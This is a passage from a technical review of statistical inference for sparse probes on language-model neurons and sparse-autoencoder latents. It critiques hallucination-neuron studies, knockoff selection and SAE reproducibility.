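$Q_G$ and the ordinary sum of the weights can differ when the weights have opposite signs. Weights of 0.1 and −0.1 add up to zero, but $Q_G$ is 0.001, which is small because the two latents nearly cancel in the prediction.

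### Testing from large groups to small ones

Meinshausen's hierarchical procedure, published in 2008, can be used when a researcher doesn't know in advance how large the groups should be. It arranges the candidates in a tree, with a single cluster of all the candidates at the top that splits into smaller clusters of correlated candidates until each candidate is alone. The researcher tests the top cluster first and tests the parts of a cluster only if the whole cluster passes. The procedure ends with the smallest clusters that pass, which may be single candidates in one branch and groups of fifty in another.

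To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, a cluster with $|C|$ of the $p$ candidates must be significant at level $0.05\,|C|/p$, so the test is stricter for smaller clusters. With 16,384 latents, the sum for a pair must be at least 4.52 standard errors from zero, and a single weight at least 4.67.

If the standard errors match those in the running example and the larger clusters have passed, the pair passes in 46% of samples, while latent 1 alone would pass in about one in 2,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from the smaller standard error of the sum, not the slightly easier threshold.

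### Choosing the clusters

The relevant correlations are between the candidates' values in the population of prompts. The researcher can estimate these from unlabelled text too, and choose the clusters before looking at the label. Clusters chosen because their members predict the label well would need a correction for selection.

Similarity between SAE directions is a less suitable criterion, because two latents with nearly the same direction may rarely be active together, and latents with different directions may be active on the same texts.

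Leaving a near-duplicate out of a cluster can undo most of the benefit of clustering. Suppose a third latent has a correlation of 0.95 with both latents in the running example. If the cluster contains only the first two, the half-width for their sum rises from 0.044 to 0.163, because part of their weight can shift to the third latent. If the cluster contains all three, the half-width for the total is 0.045. Larger clusters avoid this problem but support vaguer conclusions. At the top of the tree, the only conclusion is that some latent helps predict the label.

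Group results may also transfer better from one SAE to another. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that when an SAE is retrained, the subspaces its latents span largely reappear, even though individual latents often don't.

A significant group result does not show which members have non-zero weights, how many do, or the signs of those weights. If one latent responds to politicians' names and another to political content in general, a significant result for the pair supports the claim that political latents help to predict the label, but not that the name latent does, even if it has the larger lasso weight.

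The researcher can separate the two by collecting prompts in which they differ, such as political texts that name nobody. If this lowers their correlation from 0.95 to 0.5, the half-width of each weight's interval falls from 0.140 to 0.051 with the same number of examples. But the new weights describe the new mix of prompts and may differ from the old ones.

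## Sparse probes in language models and the hallucination neurons, 2023–2026

Researchers who fit sparse probes to language models have mostly reported how well the probes predict and said little about how uncertain the weights are. This omission matters most when a study names particular neurons. In December 2025, a group at Tsinghua University claimed that a tiny set of neurons predicts when a model will hallucinate.

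### Choosing k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for more than 100 features of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fixed the number of neurons $k$ in advance instead of letting a penalty determine it. Their two main methods begin with the neurons whose average values differ most between the classes. The first then fits a series of probes, each keeping only the neurons with the largest weights in the previous one. The second searches for the best subset with an algorithm that can prove its answer optimal, but it is feasible only for small $k$.

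An exact search proves only that no other choice fits the sample better. In the running example, latent 2 has the larger sample covariance with the target in about 24% of samples, and in those samples an exact search for the best single latent would choose latent 2 with a correct proof.

Gurnee and colleagues evaluated their probes on held-out text using precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. These scores measure how well the chosen neurons predict, but not whether other neurons would predict as well. For compound words such as "social security", one to five neurons usually stood out, but each of the top 50 in a layer still classified well by itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that duplicate others, and suggest removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search.

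One of their negative results is relevant to hallucination. Sparse probes did poorly at classifying factual statements as true or false, and accuracy kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,024, where it was 90% in the best layer. They suspected that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood. If a probe needs so many neurons, the population weights for this kind of label are unlikely to be sparse.

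### Sparse autoencoder latents on 113 data sets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with standard methods on 113 classification tasks. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, this practitioner chose them for 14 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without them.

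The measure was the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% confidence intervals were for the average difference in AUC across tasks. They can show whether SAE probes help in general, but they give no information about the weight of any latent.

Two of their latents also show that a confidence interval for a weight doesn't measure whether the relationship holds on other data. One detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The other separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the machine-written texts in that data set were more likely to end with a full stop. Both latents could have a clearly non-zero population weight and a narrow interval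 for the original prompts, even if the relationship disappeared elsewhere.

### Finding the H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They took general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled ten answers to each from the model under study. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer.

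Their candidates are the neurons of the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a vector to its layer's output, and the score measures how long that vector is compared with the whole output. At token $t$, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t\rVert_2},$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ its vector of output weights and $h_t$ the output of the layer. The score ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron at −2 and the same neuron at 2 count alike. All neurons in a layer also share the denominator. A token with an unusually small $h_t$ raises all their scores together, which can create correlation even between neurons whose activations are unrelated. Karl Pearson warned about this property of ratios in 1897.

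Gao and colleagues averaged the scores separately over the answer tokens and over all other tokens, so each response contributes two rows, for 4,000 in total. They labelled a row 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a wrong response, and 0 otherwise. They then used a logistic probe with the absolute-value penalty to select neurons, which they called H-neurons. They define these as all neurons with non-zero weights in the main text, but only those with positive weights in the detailed methods. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the selected share is 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons.

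They tuned the penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Because the selection depends partly on an experiment on the model, sample splitting is again the practical way to get valid intervals.

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On TriviaQA, the H-neuron probes for six models were 70% to 84% accurate, and the random-neuron probes were 56% to 68% accurate. Across the six models and four sets of test questions, the H-neuron probes did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that do not exist, where the H-neuron probe scored 43% and the random-neuron probe scored 51%. The tests used one sampled answer per question, so they also covered questions that a model gets right only some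 of the time.

These results are good evidence that a short list of neurons can predict wrong answers. They are weaker evidence that those neurons are special, because the probe selected the H-neurons for their ability to predict the label, which makes random neurons easy to beat. A harder test would follow Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion to remove the selected neurons and fit the probe again. If the second list predicted nearly as well as the first, the information would not be confined to the first list.

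### How the labels and the filter affect the weights

Gao and colleagues included correct answers and non-answer tokens as negative examples so that the probe would pick out neurons specific to false answers, but this design does not guarantee that it will. Half of the answer rows are labeled 1, and none of the other rows are. A neuron that responds to any answer, true or false, therefore helps predict the label and will tend to get a positive weight unless other neurons already identify the false answers almost perfectly. Such a neuron would contribute little to the reported accuracy, because the test data contain only answer tokens, but it could still be on the list of hallucination neurons.

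Keeping only questions that the model always or never answers correctly also changes the population. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and a neuron's average score falls linearly as that probability rises. If we take one answer to each question, the average probability is 2/3 for questions answered correctly and 1/3 for the rest. If we take ten answers to each question and keep only the unanimous cases, the averages are 11/12 and 1/12. The neuron's average scores in the two groups are then 2.5 times as far apart as without the filter, and only two in eleven questions remain.

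Real success probabilities are probably less evenly spread, but the direction of the effect is the same. An interval computed from the filtered data would apply to the weights in a population without borderline questions. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong cases is less of a problem, because it changes only the constant if the logistic model is correct. The label is also the same for every answer to a given question. A neuron could therefore predict it by responding to whatever makes the question hard, such as an obscure subject, even if it plays no part in how the model makes up an answer.

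### Repeating the search on Gemma 3 4B

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They began with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). All 348,160 feed-forward neurons were candidates. They used the same filter of ten right or ten wrong answers but counted refusals as wrong, so a question that the model always declined would be labelled a hallucination. They do not report how many examples remained after filtering.

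For Gemma 3 4B, the probe selected nine neurons on TriviaQA (AUC 0.81), eight on BioASQ (AUC 0.97) and four on NQ-Open (AUC 0.63). Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection replicates and that the margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones. But the margins are different quantities, because theirs are the AUC minus 0.5, while the original ones are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

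Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, allows a fairer comparison, although the test questions still differ. The new probe trained on TriviaQA reaches 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ. Gao and colleagues reported 77%, 71% and 71% for the same model. So the detection result replicates, with lower accuracy on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and higher accuracy on BioASQ.

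The new lists are much shorter than the original, which had about 35 neurons, and the penalty may be one reason. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed setting, which for 2,000 examples corresponds to $\lambda = 0.0005$ in the logistic objective given earlier. Even this small penalty can have a large effect because the scores are also small. If the 10,240 neurons of a layer contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, each would have a score of about 0.01. Unless the scores are first rescaled, a neuron whose score has a standard deviation of 0.005 is penalised as heavily as a standardised candidate at $\lambda = 0.1$. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the equivalent is $\lambda = 0.5$. With balanced labels, a standardised candidate's covariance with the prediction errors can hardly exceed 0.5, so that neuron would almost never get a weight, however well it separated right answers from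 wrong ones.

### Correlated neurons and competing rankings

Cavus and colleagues then checked whether other neurons could have replaced the selected ones in the probe. The table shows three of their diagnostics for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| Data set | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between bootstrap lists | Share also in an equally long L2 list |
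|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the probe left out. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the scores were normally distributed and unrelated, the largest of 348,159 sample correlations would typically be about 0.11 with 2,000 examples, and about 0.45 with only 100.

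The effect on a weight's standard error depends on how much each correlation exceeds 0.7. A single partner at 0.7 leaves a partial variance of 0.51 and makes the standard error 1.4 times as large as for an uncorrelated neuron, which is tolerable. The highest correlation they found, 0.973, makes it at least 4.3 times as large. Several moderately correlated partners can together inflate the standard error as much as one near-duplicate, so the partial variance would be a better diagnostic than the largest pairwise correlation, which would not show this combined effect.

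The figures support the conclusion that many of the selected neurons have close substitutes. They don't show that the lasso overwhelmingly selects from correlated clusters, as Cavus and colleagues say, because that depends on how many of the unselected neurons are also correlated above 0.7 with another neuron. Most of them might be, given 348,160 candidates and a shared denominator in each layer.

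For the last column, Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty on the squared weights, known as an L2 penalty, and took the same number of neurons, choosing those with the largest weights. The small overlap is expected when candidates are correlated. If 20 near-duplicates share a total weight of 0.2, the L2 penalty gives each about 0.01, and an isolated neuron with a weight of 0.02 ranks above them all. The lasso might instead give one of the 20 nearly the whole weight. This doesn't make either ranking more accurate than the other. The L2 ranking places neurons lower when many others share their signal, the lasso ranking depends on small differences between those neurons, and neither orders neurons by estimated population weight.

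### Overlap between resamples

Cavus and colleagues measured stability by fitting the lasso to bootstrap resamples, which are drawn with replacement from the original data set and are the same size. They compared the resulting lists of neurons by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten neurons have an index of 0.43 if they share six and 0.54 if they share seven. An average of 0.47 therefore corresponds to between six and seven shared neurons out of ten, far more than chance would produce with so many candidates.

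They treat any average below 0.7 as a warning sign, but describe this threshold as a working guideline. They used only five resamples, which give ten pairs of lists. Each list appears in four of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the averages are rough. The difference between 0.45 and 0.47 probably means nothing, and even 0.69 is not clearly below the threshold.

More resamples would make the average more precise, but it still would not be a confidence statement about a weight. Overlap, like selection frequency, does not estimate a weight, and it can be high even when a weight is zero. In the earlier example of the three political latents, the lasso keeps selecting the latent for general political content although its population weight is zero. With enough data, that latent would be on nearly every list.

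Overlap can also be low when the evidence for a weight is strong. In the running example, latent 1, taken alone with a penalty of 0.10, gets a non-zero lasso weight in only half of all samples because of where the selection threshold lies. Yet its true weight is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and a lower penalty would select it almost every time.

Bootstrap overlap can overstate or understate how often new data would give the same list. With both latents as candidates, two fresh samples agree on which enters the lasso first about 64% of the time. Two resamples of one sample agree about 71% of the time on average, because they share that sample's random errors. If one latent had a larger advantage and entered first in 99% of samples, fresh samples would agree 98% of the time and resamples only about 92%.

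Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar overlap in five other models. They retrained each of 60 probes with five random seeds, and the Jaccard index averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. They conclude that the neurons are not artefacts of one random initialisation. But the lasso objective is convex, and except in special cases it has one solution for a given data set and penalty, whatever the starting point. The differences between seeds must come from something else that changed with the seed, such as the data split or the chosen penalty, or from a solver that stopped before reaching the solution.

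### Different lists for different questions

The lists also change with the type of question. For Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues found that the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none. Three neurons from Gemma's TriviaQA list also appear on MedGemma's BioASQ list. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also on Gemma's BioASQ list.

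They calculate a probability of about $2\times10^{-17}$ for an overlap of four if both lists were random draws from all 348,160 neurons. This rules out random drawing, but no one would expect the lasso to select neurons at random. If the scores were not rescaled, the lasso also favours neurons whose scores vary widely, and the same neurons may do so on every kind of question. A better comparison would use the same procedure to predict an unrelated label, such as whether a question begins with "who", and count how many neurons the resulting list shares with the others.

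Two lists of neurons can both predict hallucination without overlapping. The probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the lists from the two data sets have no neurons in common. All six transfers between the three data sets did better than chance, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.87. These results are stronger and more direct evidence against a unique set of hallucination neurons than the correlations are.

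Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer. Their probes averaged an AUC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. But their six domains included legal reasoning, the sentiment of financial news, moral judgements and vulnerabilities in computer code, where a "hallucination" is any wrong answer. Cavus and colleagues' three collections all consist of factual questions. A probe may transfer between kinds of factual question but fail on tasks that involve a different sort of error. Low transfer also does not establish Vaddi and Vaddi's inference that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. The same neurons could matter in two domains with different weights, or the probes could depend on whatever makes questions hard in each domain.

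### Suppressing nine neurons

Cavus and colleagues also set the activations of the nine TriviaQA neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero and measured how many questions the model then answered correctly. They used 500 held-out questions and five random seeds, and repeated the experiment with seven neurons in MedGemma on BioASQ.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
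| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

They report p-values below 0.001 for Gemma and of 0.026 for MedGemma, and conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones. However, the test compares the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the unchanged model, rather than to the model with random neurons suppressed. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons causes a drop of 1.4 percentage points, and suppressing the selected neurons causes a drop of 2.4. The relevant difference is 1.0 point, or five questions in 500.

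The random baselines have no error bars, so we can only guess how uncertain that difference is. If the two interventions led to different verdicts on just 5% of the 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about one point. The difference is larger for MedGemma, at 2.7 points, but only because accuracy rose in the random condition. We would need to test many random sets of neurons to learn how often an effect this large occurs by chance.

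The p-values may be too small. MedGemma's drop of 0.9 points is a net change of four or five questions in 500. Even if only five answers changed, all from right to wrong, an exact version of the test would give a p-value of 0.06. The reported value of 0.026 therefore suggests that the test pooled the five seeds. If the seeds used the same questions, the pooled results are not independent, just as several tokens from one text are not.

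The model answered fewer questions correctly both when the neurons were suppressed and when their activity was doubled. This is another difficulty, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should, if anything, reduce false answers. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model refused more often, which this scoring counts as an error, or whether any disturbance of these neurons slightly harms it.

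### What the studies report about uncertainty

All five studies measure predictive performance, and some also measure how stable the selected list is. None reports a confidence interval for a probe weight in its main results.

| Study | Candidates | Measure of prediction | Uncertainty or stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | F1, precision and recall | Mainly point estimates |
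| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE latents | AUC | 95% intervals for average differences in AUC |
| Gao and colleagues | All feed-forward neurons | Accuracy | Comparison with random neurons |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | All feed-forward neurons | AUC | Bootstrap intervals for AUC, overlap between seeds |
| Cavus and colleagues | All feed-forward neurons | AUC | Overlap between resamples, variation across seeds |

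Vaddi and Vaddi compute their intervals by resampling the test examples while keeping the fitted probe fixed. The intervals show how precisely the test measures that probe's performance, but not how the probe would change with new training data.

A literature search also found no published de-sparsified intervals for the weights of a language-model probe. Some may exist, but the method is not standard practice. It would also have weak theoretical support for the H-neurons. With 348,160 candidates and 2,000 independent examples, the sparsity benchmark $\sqrt n/\log p$ is only about 3.5, and every list selected for Gemma 3 4B is longer. The number of non-zero population weights could be larger still.

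Intervals for submodel weights would have been much easier to obtain. A researcher could split the data from Gao and colleagues, selecting the neurons on 1,000 responses and estimating their weights on the other 1,000. The standard errors would have to be clustered by response, since each response contributes two rows. With about 35 neurons, $p^2/n$ would be about 1.2, far below the 160 in the largest simulations of the exact-inverse method. The intervals would apply only to questions that pass the filter.

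More examples would also be easy to collect, because software can check the answers. But even if all of TriviaQA's roughly 95,000 questions passed the filter, the benchmark for population weights would rise only to about 24.

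## Error-controlled selection of SAE latents, 2025–2026

Confidence intervals for population weights are reliable only if few weights are non-zero relative to the sample size, which is implausible for most probes. A researcher who only wants a list of relevant latents can instead use a method that limits how many entries are false. Two papers from late 2025 apply such methods to SAE latents. One uses knockoffs, and the other tests each latent separately and corrects for the number of tests. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015, and Candès and three co-authors published model-X, the version described here, in 2018.

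### A synthetic copy of every latent

In the knockoff method, a latent is null if it is independent of the label given all the other candidates, the same hypothesis as in Shah and Bühlmann's test:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j} .$$

If the logistic model is correct and no candidate is redundant, a latent is null exactly when its population weight is zero. Otherwise the two can differ. In the earlier example, the label depends only on the square of latent 1, so latent 2 is null, but it has a non-zero population weight because it roughly follows that square.

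The researcher first generates a synthetic copy $\tilde X_j$ of each candidate without looking at the labels. The copies must be exchangeable with the originals, meaning that swapping any set of candidates with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. For example, the copy of the latent for politicians' names must have the same correlation with the political-content latent as the original does.

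The next step is to fit a lasso to the originals and copies together and compare the two weights for each candidate:

$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A relevant latent tends to get a larger weight than its copy, so its $W_j$ is usually positive. If latent $j$ is null, swapping it with its copy also leaves their joint distribution with the label unchanged, so a non-zero $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. We can therefore estimate how many large positive values come from null latents by counting the large negative ones.

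For any positive number $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents whose $W_j$ is at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose $W_j$ is $-t$ or less. The method selects every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ among the values $|W_j|$ for which

$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t) .$$

This rule, called knockoff+, keeps the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null latents among those selected, at or below the target $q$. For example, if $q$ is 10% and 30 latents are at or above $t$, then $t$ satisfies the rule if at most two latents are at or below $-t$, because $(1 + 2)/30 = 10\%$.

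The guarantee holds at any sample size, for any relation between latents and label, and for any number of relevant latents, so the sparsity benchmark that limits the de-sparsified lasso does not apply. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the candidates. The added 1 also sets a minimum list length. With a target of 10%, the method selects either no latents or at least ten, so it could not have returned the lists of four and eight neurons that Cavus and colleagues found.

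An FDR of 10% is an average over repeated samples, so any one list might contain 20% null latents, and the method doesn't identify which ones they are. It also doesn't estimate effect sizes, and a latent that adds almost nothing to the prediction still counts as a correct selection. $W_j$ is the difference between the shrunken weights of a latent and an artificial variable, so it can't replace a corrected weight with a confidence interval.

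### 129 latents for film reviews

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an SAE on one of the middle layers. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 of these 512, with a threshold of 0.158.

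The filter did not use the labels, so it did not favour latents that happened to match them in this sample. But it changed the null hypothesis, because each latent only had to add information about the label beyond the other 511 candidates, not beyond the whole dictionary. Some of the 129 may therefore be stand-ins for more specific latents that the filter removed. Enkhbayar reduced the list because estimating the covariance matrix reliably takes more examples than latents. Unlabelled film reviews could have helped with this estimate, since the copies do not depend on the labels.

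The best evidence in the results is the imbalance between large positive and large negative values. Because 129 latents passed, at most 11 can have had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or less. Enkhbayar also emphasises the gap between the statistics of the selected latents and the rest, which has an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.79. This is weak evidence, because selecting the highest values always creates a gap. If all 512 values were random draws from one normal distribution, Cohen's d between the top quarter and the rest would be about 2.7.

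Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the active latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because the method limits false selections but not missed ones. It may miss a relevant latent whose effect is small or whose copy resembles it too closely.

The study appears to have missed some relevant latents. Of its 512 values of $W_j$, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If null latents split evenly between these two groups, at most about 360 latents are null and at least about 152 are relevant. The study selected only 129, and some of those are probably null. Chance could change the figure of 152 by about 20 in either direction, but it is a lower bound.

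Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative values as actively misleading, but chance can explain them. The method expects about half of the null latents to have negative values because their copies score higher than the originals by chance, and the threshold relies on these cases.

### Normal copies of latents that are mostly zero

Enkhbayar drew the copies from a multivariate normal distribution with the means and covariances of the 512 latents, but SAE latents are far from normal. The latent with the third-highest $W_j$, for example, was active on only 5% of the sentences. If a latent is 1 on 5% of sentences and 0 on the rest, a normal variable with the same mean and variance is negative 41% of the time, while the latent never is. These negative values distinguish the copy from the original, so the two are not exchangeable.

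The paper acknowledges the normal approximation in its abstract but later claims FDR control regardless of the distribution. That would be true only if the copies were drawn from the correct distribution.

The damage may be small if the label depends almost linearly on the latents, because a linear probe depends mostly on covariances, which the copies match. It can be large if the relation is curved, as in the example of the squared latent. If latent 1 is symmetric around zero, the two latents are uncorrelated, so a normal copy of latent 2 is almost pure noise. Latent 2 helps the probe approximate the square and its copy does not, so latent 2 gets a large positive $W_j$ although it is null, and more data makes this false selection more likely. A valid copy would follow the square as closely as latent 2 does, so $W_j$ would be equally likely to be positive or negative.

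A simulation could measure how much this matters in practice by keeping the real latents, generating artificial labels from a known subset of them, and counting the false selections.

### Copies that resemble their originals

Correlation between latents also limits how different the copies can be. For latents with variance 1, Enkhbayar's method gives every original the same correlation with its copy, $1-s$, where

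$$s = \min(2\lambda_{\min},\ 0.95)$$

and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. A single pair of latents with a correlation of 0.95 brings $\lambda_{\min}$ down to 0.05 or less, so $s$ is at most 0.10. All 512 copies then have a correlation of at least 0.90 with their originals, including copies of latents that are unrelated to the pair. Competing with such a copy makes the standard error of a latent's least-squares weight at least 2.3 times as large as competing with an uncorrelated one.

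In the running example, the copy of latent 1 would be roughly 0.97 times latent 2 plus a little noise. Because latent 2 closely resembles latent 1, the copy does too.

The theory also permits a separate $s_j$ for each candidate, which would stop one pair from affecting all the others. But $s_j$ cannot exceed twice the candidate's partial variance, so near-duplicates have similar copies and no choice of $s_j$ restores the lost power. Unlike the nodewise penalty, though, correlation does not make knockoffs invalid. With correct copies, the FDR stays below the target, but the method selects fewer latents.

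### Testing each latent separately

Economists who collect free-text answers in an experiment do not know in advance which topics the treatment will affect. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents as a ready-made list of possible topics. The method runs each answer through a language model with a pretrained SAE and codes each latent as 1 if it is active on any token and 0 otherwise. This gives one row per answer, which avoids the problem of dependent tokens.

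The hypotheses are simpler than in the knockoff method. For latent $j$, the null is that the treatment has no effect on the probability that the latent is active in an answer:

$$H_{0,j}:\ E[Y_{ij}(1)-Y_{ij}(0)] = 0 ,$$

where $Y_{ij}(1)$ and $Y_{ij}(0)$ are the values that latent $j$ would have in person $i$'s answer with and without the treatment. The other latents do not enter the hypothesis. If the treatment makes people write about politicians, both the latent for politicians' names and the latent for political content should pass, whereas knockoffs would look for what each adds to the other.

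Carlson controls the probability of $k$ or more false rejections, usually with $k=5$ and a limit of 5%. A bootstrap simulates the test statistics under the null and records the fifth-largest in each round. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of these values. It is less strict than the cutoff for simultaneous intervals, which is based on the largest statistic. Carlson proves that the method controls this probability in large samples with far more latents than texts, as long as $k$ is small.

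The table gives the results of three experiments. In the first, people read an expert's explanation of inflation and wrote their own the next day. In the second, they chose between a news article about inflation and one about an unrelated subject. In the third, they explained why another person opposed defunding the police. The treatment varied whether that person had first read an article supporting this view.

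| Experiment | Answers | Latents tested | Rejections, $k=1$ | Rejections, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

With $k=5$, we can be 95% confident that at most four rejections in a given list are false. Four is 2.5% of the 162 latents in the first experiment, but 24% of the 17 in the second. Carlson also shows how to convert this limit on the number of false rejections into a limit on their share of the list. In the first experiment, the researcher could add the next 13 latents and still be 95% confident that no more than a tenth of the 175 are false, whereas an FDR target of 10% would limit only the average share.

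The findings largely agree with the original studies. In the first experiment, a latent for words such as "consumer" and "demand" rose nearly as much in frequency as the topic the original researchers had coded by hand, which rose by 37.8 percentage points. In the third, all five latents that passed the strictest test concerned articles or cited sources, so the five rejections amounted to roughly one finding. In the fourth, on emails written with or without ChatGPT, the method found 128 latents, some of which responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". With only 138 emails, a latent active in 5% of them appeared in about seven, and large-sample theory offers little assurance for latents that rare.

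Carlson sets aside 10% to 20% of the texts to measure how well a language model's short description of each latent predicts which texts the latent is active in. The accuracy score can be misleading for rare latents, because if a latent is active in 5% of texts, a description that never applies is 95% accurate. These tests don't need a split because the SAE, and therefore the list of hypotheses, is independent of the experiment's data.

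Carlson also analysed 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation and tested, for each of 3,915 latents, whether its probability of being active was zero. The 818 rejections mean little, because a latent that is active in even one answer refutes that hypothesis without a statistical test. The accompanying intervals are more useful. For example, the interval for a latent that responds to political commentary runs from 84% to 94% of answers.

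A probing researcher could use the same method to compare right and wrong answers from a language model. Because answers aren't randomly assigned to be right or wrong, a rejection would show that a latent is more common or less common in wrong answers than in right ones, but would not give the latent's weight in a probe or its effect on the model's output.

### Retraining the dictionary

The error rates in both papers are for a fixed SAE, as are the intervals for probe weights. Carlson argues that choosing among SAEs to get a desired result is unlikely to work, because their features are to some degree universal. How far this holds depends partly on whether retraining the SAE produces the same latents.

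Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent there. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

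The shares depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations at each token, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and the standard ReLU SAE uses an L1 penalty. The table compares SAEs with similar numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
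| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most reproducible type of SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately. More training does not eliminate instability, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

If Enkhbayar's 129 latents were as reproducible as the average TopK latent in this study, about 97 would have a counterpart in a retrained SAE. The other 32 would outnumber the 13 or so false selections that an FDR of 10% allows on average. The number with counterparts could be higher, because Enkhbayar kept only the most active latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones. They also found that removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Delisle and Tan's result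 is less reassuring, because most of GPT-2's 50 most influential latents had no match after retraining. The training set-ups differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise, because the subspace they span largely reappears even when the individual latents do not. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 true features in a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

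The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Latents had to match one-to-one in both the direction that activates them and the direction they add to the reconstruction. For Gemma 2 2B and a TopK variant, the share of matching latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

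Even these figures may overstate how well SAEs with different starting values would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, both latents have the same index number, which is very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random values.

But single-latent probes were about as accurate with the smaller SAEs as with the reference. Accuracy on held-out texts therefore does not show that a probe has found a reproducible latent.

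Both studies measure whether the same directions reappear when an SAE is retrained. Even a latent that reappears in every SAE could have a different population probe weight in each, because retraining changes many of the other candidate latents.

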